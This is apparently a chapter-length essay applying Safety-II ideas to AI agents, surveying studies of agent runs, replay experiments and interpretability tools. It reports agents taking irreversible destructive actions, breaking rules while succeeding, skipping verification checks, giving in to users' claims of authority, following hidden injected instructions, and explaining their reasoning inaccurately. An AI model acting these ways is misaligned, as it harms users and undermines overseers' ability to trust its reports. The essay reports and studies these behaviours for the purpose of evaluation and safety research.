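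A good outcome is judged by the state of things at the end of a run, while work done well means that the agent made sound choices at each step, given what it could have known at the time, and did no damage outside the task. The annotators in this study applied a similar standard, marking a step as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and led away from a solution. The condition about available evidence guards against hindsight.

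The study covers 2,518 runs on tests of software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. It reports two of the figures below exactly, and the other two are calculated from its percentages.

| | Task solved | Task not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found a first mistake | 343 | about 780 |
| Annotators found no such mistake | about 805 | 588 |

The 343 runs solved despite a mistake are 14% of all runs and about three in ten solved runs. Anyone who looks only at outcomes will count them as clean successes. The 588 failures without an identifiable mistake fit Hollnagel's view that a bad outcome need not come from one bad step, though some of those tasks may have been too hard.

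Cases like the deleted experiment were rare. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs, or about 1% at most, included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. But a simple search for suspicious commands would have missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions the researchers identified across all the runs.

Whether an outcome is good also depends on who judges it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, and an agent passes if its fix passes the project's tests. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had project maintainers review fixes that agents had written for these bugs. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*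 (2026) concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism.

An agent can also reach the right result while breaking a rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and found it in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and in 78% of a Mistral model's successes on airline tasks. The measure also counts runs in which the agent departed from what the user wanted or left a question unanswered. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect outcome score and found some in which the agent did arithmetic itself when it should have used a calculator tool, writing for example that $248 + $259 = $507. That sum is correct, but an agent that skips the calculator could get another one wrong.

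Another rule in those tests forbade the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke it in 128 of 140 runs. When an agent breaks a rule in almost every run and the work still turns out well, the rule may be the problem. A researcher of normal work would find out what the rule was for before calling the runs corrupt, just as a hospital should find out why nurses leave the trolley in the corridor.

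### Passing by luck

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often an agent passes a test by a poor route. They analysed 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Their software labelled each step as exploring, changing code, checking or bookkeeping. For each run, it then merged other successful runs on the same task into a map of known routes to a solution. A run scored well if it followed much of the map and moved in a sensible order from exploring to changing code to checking.

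The software rated 20.2% of the passing runs as ideal and 69.1% as solid. The remaining 10.7%, or 122 runs, were "lucky passes", which the researchers sorted into five kinds.

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent kept making similar attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | The agent fixed part of the problem, and the tests did not cover the rest |
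| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a short change and checked nothing |
| Different but valid | 15 | The agent took a route that the other runs had not taken |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent wandered for a long time before it succeeded |

The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate, at 77.3%, but 18.7% of its passes were lucky, and it produced a disproportionate number of the unverified ones. A firm that chose a model by pass rate would not have known how many of its passes were lucky or unverified.

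The score does not show that these "lucky" passes were due to luck, however. The researchers set the cutoff roughly where an earlier version of the score had best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot, so a lucky pass is a success that looks rather like a failure. Showing that luck was involved would require rerunning the agent on the same task and finding that it passed less often than agents with better scores.

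The score also penalizes unusual routes, which is a problem for Safety-II. Fifteen of the 122 lucky passes took valid alternative routes. Someone studying normal work might read those first, because an agent that leaves the familiar route may have met a condition that the others did not. The incomplete fixes are a different problem, since they mostly reveal gaps in the tests.

### Twenty runs of one job

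Suppose the engineer has an agent copy the nightly backup to the storage service and then restore one file from the copy to check that the file opens. She runs the job twenty times under conditions that look the same. All twenty copies are good, but in three runs the agent skips the test restore.

All twenty runs had the same outcome, but three followed a worse process because the agent skipped the check. This comparison doesn't explain why it did so. The agent may have been adjusting to conditions, such as a slow storage service that made it hard to finish within a time limit. The difference may also have been chance variation. A model normally picks each piece of text with some randomness, so the same input can lead to a restore in one run and no restore in the next.

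If the agent skips the check when the service is slow, the engineer learns that the time limit is too tight, which may put other checks at risk too. If it skips the check at random, there is no such condition to find, and she should have the program do the restore instead of the model.

Three skips in twenty runs is weak evidence even of how often the agent skips. The observed rate is 15%, but the data are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate is 15%, another twenty runs would have a 4% chance of containing no skips. An engineer who changed the instructions between the two batches might then wrongly conclude that the change had worked.

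To show that the skipping responds to conditions, she first needs a condition that differed between runs and that the agent could have seen before it decided. She can often find one in the trace. Suppose the service was slow in five of the twenty runs, and all three skips were among those five. There are 1,140 ways to choose three runs out of twenty, and only 10 of them include only slow runs. If the skips were unrelated to the service's speed, the chance of all three falling in slow runs would be 10 in 1,140, or less than 1%.

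That seems convincing only if she suspected the slow service beforehand. If she checked ten unrelated conditions, each present in five runs, the chance that at least one would match the skips this well is about 8%. She should treat a pattern found by searching as a hunch and test it on new runs. If the agent again skips more often when the service is slow, it is responding to the slowness or to something that tends to accompany it, such as the hour. She could tell which only by changing the speed and leaving everything else the same.

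A condition such as a slow run may make the agent more likely to skip the check without making it skip every time, just as a nurse on a busy night may still check the trolley more often than not. The comparison is therefore between skip rates, which can't be measured from a single run.

Reasoning text may help a little. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) had a model check agents' reasoning for three signs: the agent notes that time is short, treats a strict rule as flexible, or argues that reaching the goal justifies breaking the rule. If such remarks appeared in the three runs with a skip and in none of the other seventeen, that would support the idea that the skips were adjustments. Finding no such remarks would prove little, since models often don't mention what influenced them.

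### What repeated runs have shown

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. Two runs of the same task typically used the same tools in the same order but with different details, such as search terms. If this is generally true, the engineer can ignore most differences in wording and concentrate on missing or added steps. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that switching off the model's randomness doesn't make the runs identical, because a small difference in what a tool returns can lead the agent down another path. The paper adds that an agent can be consistent but wrong every time.

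*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) used OSWorld, a collection of everyday tasks, to test agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. A researcher who saw one successful run of each task it solved would have badly overestimated what the agent could do routinely.

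The researchers then looked for the sources of this variation by changing one thing at a time and measuring the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts. Removing the models' randomness helped two small models but lowered a third's share from 22.2% to 16.6%, so randomness was evidently not the main obstacle. Clearer instructions helped more, raising GPT-5's share from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%. The researchers consulted the grading program when they wrote these instructions, so some of the earlier failures probably came from reasonable readings of a vague request. In those cases the agent may have done good work despite the bad outcome.

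Cosmetic changes to the computer environment, which made no difference to the task, lowered Claude's share to 55.7%. GPT-5's share also fell, though this could be chance, and the share of a third model, Kimi, hardly changed. This complicates the engineer's question, because an agent can respond reliably to a condition that gives it no reason to act differently. She might find that the agent skips the restore whenever a status message has a certain wording. That would be worth knowing, but it would be neither chance nor an adjustment in Hollnagel's sense, since the change would not fit the work to anything.

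*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) gives a clear example of an agent skipping a check under certain conditions. Users pressured an agent in various ways to make a change that required a valid verification code. Ministral 3B, a small model, acted without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed some authority. The model gave in to 36% of such claims and to at most 5% of any other kind of pressure. The researchers chose which pressure each conversation contained, so chance is a poor explanation for this difference. Five other models, including two versions of GPT-6, never made this mistake in 960 such conversations each.

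### What successful agents do differently

When agents attempted the same task, successful runs tended to be longer than failed ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer on 263. They averaged 44.0 steps, against 39.6 for the failures. Earlier studies had reported that failed runs are longer, which would make length a warning sign. Each agent's failed runs were also longer in this study, by between 14% and 112%, when task difficulty was not taken into account, but hard tasks take longer and also fail more often.

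The order of an agent's work predicted success better than its length did. Agents that read more of the code before their first edit solved more tasks, and the delay before that edit had a correlation of 0.68 with the success rate. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). More checking also went with more success (0.50), although one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no checking. The study covered only 19 agents, and stronger models may both read first and solve more for unrelated reasons. Each agent attempted each task once, so the study did not measure how many results would change on a second attempt.

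Agents also kept the same habits whether the correct fix was small or large. One that used Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, while one that used Claude 4 Sonnet always waited about nine steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção infer that agents do not adapt their strategy to the task. If so, there might be few adjustments to study. But an agent cannot see the size of the correct fix when it starts, so it had little to adapt to. The study also did not vary the conditions that matter most in Safety-II, such as time pressure or a missing tool.

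Rahman and colleagues studied how agents recover from mistakes and found that noticing a mistake made little or no difference to whether they solved the task. In software engineering, agents solved the task in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In computer use, they solved it in 18% of cases when they noticed and 16% when they did not. The researchers used a model to determine what counted as noticing, and they describe the result as preliminary.

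They attribute the difference to the agents' surroundings. A software project usually has tests, which expose errors the agent missed and confirm when a fix works. A computer screen rarely provides comparable feedback. If this is right, it is the most useful result here for Safety-II, because it identifies something outside the agent that makes ordinary work succeed, as a first officer's cross-checking does in a cockpit. A firm that cut back on tests to save money because its agents usually succeeded might be removing the cause of their success.

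### How close this comes to Safety-II

These studies have a full record of successes as well as failures, which hospitals almost never have. Researchers can therefore count how often a habit appears in each, which is what the committee worrying about slips needed. The studies also show that successful and failed runs often have the same features, since many successful runs contain mistakes and many failed runs contain no obvious ones.

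In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs in which agents worked at a command line. In the 610 successful runs, they marked where an agent made a decisive error and recovered, and counted the steps recovery took. How agents recover is a good question to ask about normal work, but the paper uses the successes mostly as a comparison for the 1,184 failures. In half of those failures, the decisive error came by the seventh step, while the first visible sign of trouble came around the sixteenth.

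Benchmarks also remove much of what Safety-II studies. Every run starts from the same prepared state, nobody is waiting for the result, no colleague has agreed to do part of the job, and nothing downstream depends on the outcome. Success means passing the grader, and METR's maintainers often disagreed with its results. Most of this research therefore studies which habits go with passing tests. It provides methods for Safety-II, but few findings about everyday work.

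A study of deployed work could start with a job like the nightly backup, which runs 365 times a year under conditions that vary naturally. The researchers would pick nights at random, whether or not anything had gone wrong. If the agent skips the test restore on 15% of nights, thirty randomly chosen nights would almost certainly include at least one skip. For each night, the researchers would need the trace and some record of the circumstances the trace leaves out. The people who depend on the backup would judge the outcome, preferably some weeks later, after somebody has tried to use a backup. Readers who know the job would then look for steps that vary, and compare that variation with how much the agent's behavior varies when nothing has changed.

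The closest thing to a study of normal work seems to be *SWE-chat*, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. A model rated how successful each session was, and 87.5% scored 50 or more. The researchers then read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions by hand, calling this end of the distribution "more interesting". *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined the SWE-chat sessions with others, for a total of 20,574 from 1,639 software projects, and studied what went wrong. Most of the material for a study of normal work is therefore already available, but researchers have mainly used it to learn about failures.

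The same sessions also suggest that an agent's success often depends partly on the person working with it. When the researchers classified how people worked with the agents, the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the goal fixed and meticulously corrects the agent's output. A session may end well because a developer noticed a bad assumption halfway through, so a study of only the agent's steps would miss part of the reason the work succeeded.

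## Finding out why by running the work again

The engineer whose agent sometimes skips the test restore can return the agent to the moment before it decided, change one thing it saw, and let it continue. A ward manager cannot take the nurse back to 02:16, and if the hospital staged the same night in a training room, she would remember how the first one went. An agent works only from the record that the program gives it, so it does not remember the first run after it is restored to an earlier moment. Engineers call it replay when they restore an agent and its surroundings to an earlier state and run it again, with or without a change.

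### Why reading a trace is not enough

Many studies of why agents fail rely on a person or a model to read the finished trace and name the problem, for example "did not verify its work". In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such a label cannot show whether the problem caused the failure or only occurred alongside it. They cite researchers who sorted the problems in 150 traces into 14 kinds and found that failures to verify were frequent in successful runs too.

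Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this difficulty themselves when they analysed tests of whether hidden instructions can trick agents into unsafe actions. In 84.9% of the runs where the trick worked, the instructions had reached the agent in a reply from an online service. This doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous, because the designers of the tests had put the instructions there in 84.6% of the tasks. The slip appeared in 80% of hospital A's errors for the same reason. After adjusting for the kind of task and trick, they found an odds ratio of 1.15, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02, so they could not tell from the data whether the route mattered.

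Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels by replay. For 47 failed attempts by a coding agent at SWE-bench Verified tasks, they restored the state after selected steps and restarted the agent many times from each one. The share of restarts that succeeded estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t within its remaining steps. The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). In one run, a routine search at step 6 turned the agent towards the wrong part of the code, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts before the search to none in 32 after it.

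Four models also read the 47 traces and marked the first mistake in each, following the rubric that Rahman and colleagues used. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. The second figure is a little unfair to the models, since restarts often can't attribute the largest loss to one step either. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss.

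The researchers had mixed in ten successful runs, and the two newest models each marked a mistake in eight of them. A human reader and a fifth model each marked a mistake in at most one. A firm that has a model read its ordinary runs may therefore receive a long list of mistakes that did no harm.

### Restoring, changing one thing and continuing

Suppose the engineer asks an agent to move the customer database to a new server and doesn't mention backups. Before it copies anything, the agent restores one table from last night's backup to see whether it opens, and the migration then goes well. She wants to know why it checked, because she wants it to check every time. Two earlier events in the trace may have prompted the check. The agent had logged in to the wrong server by mistake and corrected itself, and it had read a log with the line "Backup finished with 2 warnings". It may also check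 before every migration, whatever happens earlier.

Following Pakhomov and Nijkamp, she would restore three things as they were just before the check: the environment, such as files and databases; the process state, which is what the running programs hold, such as open connections; and the history, which is the text the model receives. She would first measure whether the restored copy behaves like the original run. Then she would change only the history, let the same model continue many times from each version, and compare how often it checks.

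Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of change. The table applies them to the migration, with invented results from 20 continuations each.

| History | What differs in the example | Runs with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing | 18 |
| Repaired history | The login to the wrong server becomes a correct login | 17 |
| Another source | The line about warnings appears in the engineer's message instead of the log | 19 |
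| Neutral filler | A line of the same length about the weather replaces the warnings | 6 |
| Inserted error | A note states, wrongly, that somebody tested the backup an hour ago | 4 |

With the filler, the number of runs with a check fell from 18 to 6. If the warnings had no influence, chance would produce a drop this large about once in 8,000 such experiments. The agent's own mistake and the source of the warnings hardly mattered. On a night without warnings, the agent would usually start the migration with an untested backup, so the engineer should have the program do the check. She has also learned that one outdated sentence can defeat the check.

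Researchers have tried each kind of change, mostly in simpler settings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or its memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the apparent source. In another experiment, researchers had agents play a cooperation game and replaced most of the 80-round record with invented cooperative rounds. One model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

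Ordinary work also changes an agent's history, because programs often replace a long record with a summary to save space. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that agents solved fewer tasks as the space for their history shrank, even though they could look up the lost information again. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) continued the work from individual summaries and found that a small number of them caused the severe harm, while most caused only some extra work.

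Editing the history works less well when the agent's mistake also changed the environment. If the agent had deleted a file on the wrong server, the edited history would show no mistake, but the file would still be missing. That combination would never occur in practice. The engineer would have to restore the run to a point before the mistake, or repair both the history and the server.

### What the check was worth

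The table shows why the agent checked, but not whether the check helped. The backup was sound, so the migration would have gone well without the check. *VERSE* (2026) describes a method that removes steps from a successful run and accepts the shorter version if it still solves the task. This method would probably remove the check from the migration. Leveson's objection to learning from success applies here too.

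To learn what the check protects against, the engineer also has to change the environment. She can damage the backup in her restored copy, interrupt the migration halfway, and compare runs with and without the check. Changes to the environment can have large effects. In a study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% when the researchers reset the code to a correct version before each bug, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on inherited code.

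The test collection Who&When Pro comes close to this. According to *ReCast* (2026), its designers inserted one controlled error into each of many successful runs and kept only those that then failed, leaving 12,326 failures with a known cause. For a study of normal work, the discarded runs might be more useful, because something in them made up for the error and they still succeeded.

### Whether the restored moment is the same

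All of this depends on accurate restoration, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how easily it can go wrong. They used an environment in which tools fail at random at a set rate, and took snapshots at 24 points in its tasks. A fixed script, rather than a model, chose every action and retried whenever a tool failed. They then compared the original run with a run restored from a snapshot with exactly the same stored contents.

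When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and at 20% it did so in 20. The runs differed because of the random numbers that decided when tools failed. A program draws these numbers from a long sequence determined by a starting number, the seed. The restored runs had the right seed, but the snapshot did not include the original run's position in the sequence, so the tools failed at different moments. Once the researchers saved and restored the position as well, all 24 runs matched at both rates.

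The usual precautions would have missed the error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run exposed it. Comparing outcomes would have missed it too, because the script kept retrying and so reached the same final result every time. The experiment did not involve a model, so it cannot show how much such differences would change a model's behaviour.

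In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found similar trouble in an archive of real agent runs. They replayed all 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, without calling the model again. With the archive's declared settings, 42 replays matched the original runs. When they reset the random numbers before every step, 68 matched. Most mismatches were in printed text about expiring logins. In four runs, the printed output and the test result matched but the database contents differed, so an agent that continued from there might have read different data.

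### What replays have found so far

Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the standard they propose, and few others come close to it. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures from summaries. One model identified a single paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent from it, and the other identified three. Several groups do rerun parts of the work, mostly to repair failures.

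In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model read a failed run by a team of agents, propose what had gone wrong, edit a message or plan at the suspected point of failure and resume the run. The edited runs succeeded in 18% to 28% of attempts at research tasks and 49% at mathematics problems. Replay also exposed wrong diagnoses. In one run, the model blamed an agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened. When the edited message told the agent to open the file, it did, and the run failed again. On the research tasks, the replays left 29% to 67% of the diagnoses undecided, often because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction.

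A resumed run can also succeed by luck, so researchers need to resume some runs without any change. *MASIF* (2026) compared repairs with unchanged replays in seven settings, and repairs clearly did better in four. In a setting that used the same collection of mathematics problems as Ma and colleagues, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and repairs added no clear benefit. Ma and colleagues' main results lack this control. The models may have differed, but much of their 49% could come from replaying the runs rather than from the repairs.

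Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the control into their score:

(success rate after a corrected action) − (success rate after the agent's own action, replayed)

They tested it on 62 failures of small models in a simulated retailer's back office, selected because rerunning them unchanged rarely succeeded (3.5% on average). Of 13 models that proposed one corrected action for each failure, the best raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Canale and Soulis add that an effective correction need not identify the earliest cause. For example, making a fresh backup could save a badly planned migration without addressing why the plan was bad.

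Rerunning the whole task is a poor substitute for replay. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs with the model's randomness set to its lowest level. Rerunning from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, compared with 81% for replay. One correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.2% of the failures, while up to three complete attempts repaired at most 6.9%.

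Where the engineer restores the run also affects the answer. If the engineer resumes the migration from an early step, the agent makes every later decision again, so even an irrelevant early step will seem to influence the result. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by having the agent decide again at each step in turn and identifying the cause as the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. This rule found the planted cause in a three-step artificial example, but Shah has not validated it on real agents.

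### What replay cannot reach

A model that runs on a provider's computers may respond differently to identical text. Shah attributes this partly to rounding differences that depend on which other requests the provider processes at the same time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to such a model with the same seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the originals. When they used a model on computers they controlled, all 34 matched. So with a hosted model, the engineer can compare how often the agent checks under each version, as in the table, but she can't recreate the original night exactly.

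The outside world may also have changed since the original run. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) separates replays that return the recorded result of a tool call from replays that make the call again, and treats agreement with the current world as a separate requirement. If the agent emailed customers about the migration, a restored run that makes the call again will email them a second time. If the run receives only the recorded result, it cannot react to anything new. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves and restores remote services along with local files, including services that have no save-and-restore feature of their own. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

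In a rerun, a user's responses are harder to reproduce than the state of a service. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies in a conversation and then replays the user's later messages as recorded, but a real user might have responded differently to the changed reply. This matters most in sessions where the developer often corrects the agent.

Replays also take a lot of computation and engineering work. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, and they could accurately restore only about three quarters of the runs they tried. Ma and colleagues report that even adding the ability to save and resume a run took considerable engineering effort. The migration table would take 100 continuations to examine a single decision, so the engineer can practically do this only for decisions that matter. She would still have to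 read ordinary traces to find them.

Some causes lie outside the history. Without the warnings, the invented agent still checked the backup in 6 of 20 runs, perhaps out of a habit acquired in training. The engineer can swap in another model and see whether the habit disappears. If it does, she knows that the model matters, but she needs interpretability research to explain what in the model produces the check. Other causes lie in the organization. If a manager moved the migration to a night when nobody was on call, a replay can show how the agent responds to that schedule but not why the manager chose it.

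### The "what if" question

The nurse's answer to "What if nobody had been in the corridor?" was a prediction that the hospital still had to check. With replay, the engineer can run the agent as many times as her resources allow and see what it does instead of predicting it. She can also try conditions that would be dangerous on a ward or on a live database.

The nurse's answer has other advantages. It takes a minute, and it can cover a night that would be very hard to reconstruct. She can give a reason, and she can correct the question if the interviewer has misunderstood the work. She may also mention the "5.0" on the screen, while a replay tests only the change that somebody thought to make. An agent's explanation can also give the engineer some ideas to test. Suppose the engineer asks the agent why it checked the backup, and it replies that its login to the wrong server had made it cautious.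 That sounds reasonable, but in replays with the login repaired, the agent still checked in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 18 without the repair.

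## Whether interpretability can recover why a model adapted

By replaying the database migration, the engineer learned that the agent sometimes tests the backup even without the warnings, but not what in the model makes it do so. Interpretability researchers look for the answer in the model's internal computations. If they could find the reason for an action there, the engineer would have the kind of explanation the ward manager wanted from the nurse, without having to trust anyone's account.

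### From a prompt to a tested cause

A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer to choose the next piece of text. Anyone with the model's files can print these numbers, but they are hard to interpret, partly because a typical unit in the network responds to many unrelated things. Circuit tracing turns them into a chain of steps that people can recognize. Anthropic introduced it in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example in the second paper is the sum 36 + 59, which the model gets right.

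The researchers first train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model. Its units, called features, are each active for only a few inputs and often match something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them. The researchers then give the model the prompt, record which features are active, and calculate how strongly each one influences the others and the final answer. This produces a graph from the input to the answer. Wherever the second network's output differs from the original's, they add a correction that nobody can interpret.

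Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so software removes the least important parts. The usual settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers name the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains parallel routes. On one, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On another, a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

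At this stage the graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the imitation. To test it, the researchers change some of the original model's features and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

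When asked, the model described the schoolbook method, which resembles none of this. Lindsey and colleagues also traced that conversation and found the same features behind the answer, so the model had not switched methods. They suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process that shaped its circuits directly.

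Tracing has one large advantage over replay: it does not have to start from a guess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives another example, in which Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes, but they found that features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. They also found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in academic citations, where the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. No one would have thought to test for that feature there. Researchers of normal work need a method that can find unsuspected influences, since nobody had thought to ask about the "5.0" on the nurse's screen either.

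The method often fails, though. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model computed. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have replicated and extended the work, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, presents their results.

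The most important gap for agents is that circuit tracing doesn't explain why a model attends to, or draws on, particular earlier parts of its input. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked that option as the one to pick, but not how the model recognized 1945 as correct. The backup agent's most interesting step was similar, because it picked one old password out of a long record. A graph might show only that the agent used the password because it was in the record, not why it picked that one.

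### Turning internal states into sentences

Other tools produce descriptions in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The engineer could stop the migration just before the check and ask such an oracle whether the agent was worried about the backup. The researchers trained the oracles on a wide mix of questions so that they could answer new ones, including some about information that appeared nowhere in the text.

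Oracles are hard to evaluate because they can be right for the wrong reason. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. Its answer would be that the agent was worried because the log mentioned warnings, which anyone who had read the log could have guessed. The outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study were in the same position. Oracles can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

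Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built in a check. One model turns an activation into a short text, and a second model, which sees only the text, tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match. Their measure of success is:

1 − (error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

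A score of 0 means the text was no help, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. After learning to summarize text, the pairs of models start at about 0.3 to 0.4, and they reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that each statement in it is true. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually stay close to the theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring pieces of text. They also tested whether they could change the model's behaviour by editing a description. For the "grab it" couplet, they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and nudged Claude Opus 4.6 in the direction of the difference. The model then often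 ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the change worked only about half the time.

A third approach trains a model to describe itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of correct explanations and trained models on them. The models learned to explain, among other things, which parts of the input had influenced an answer, which is close to what the engineer wants to know about the warnings. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Karvonen and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour, found no such advantage. The results may differ partly because some of Li and colleagues' questions were about internal features rather than behaviour.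 Li and colleagues' models also learn any mistakes the existing methods make.

### Whether a model can report its own states

All these tools need training or outside help. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether an ordinary model can notice what is going on inside it. Conversation alone cannot settle this, because a model trained on a great deal of writing about inner experience can describe one convincingly. Lindsey therefore planted the answer, as the hint tests do. He recorded the activation pattern that goes with a concept, such as loudness or text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual and compared its reply with what he had planted.

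The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In other experiments, models showed some ability to recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from the text they had read. These results qualify the idea that an agent remembers only the record of a run. If the same model rereads the same record, it computes largely the same internal states again, so its reply may draw on some of what was there when it acted. This doesn't hold if a newer model reads the record or the record has been shortened.

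In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues confirm that models sometimes detect a planted concept and report no false alarms, and they find this ability mostly in models trained to act as assistants. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models, with less favorable results. The models could tell that something was odd even when they could not say what it was, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Wrong guesses also came sooner than right ones. If an agent says that something about the backup made it cautious, its claim that something affected it may deserve more trust than its claim that the backup was the cause.

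The most ambitious claim comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July. They looked for the part of a model's activity that it could put into words if the occasion arose. For each layer, they measured how a small change in an activation would affect the model's output at that point and later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The averaging is meant to separate what the model is ready to talk about from what it happens to say in one context. The calculation is:

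word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activation and J is the averaged effect. The function norm rescales the result, W turns it into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words serve as a description of h.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, words such as "halfway" and "done" scored highly, though neither the prompt nor the reply contained them. In other cases, high-scoring words showed the model noticing a bug in code and treating search results as an attempt to manipulate it. When the researchers suppressed this part of the model's activity, it still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with complex reasoning.

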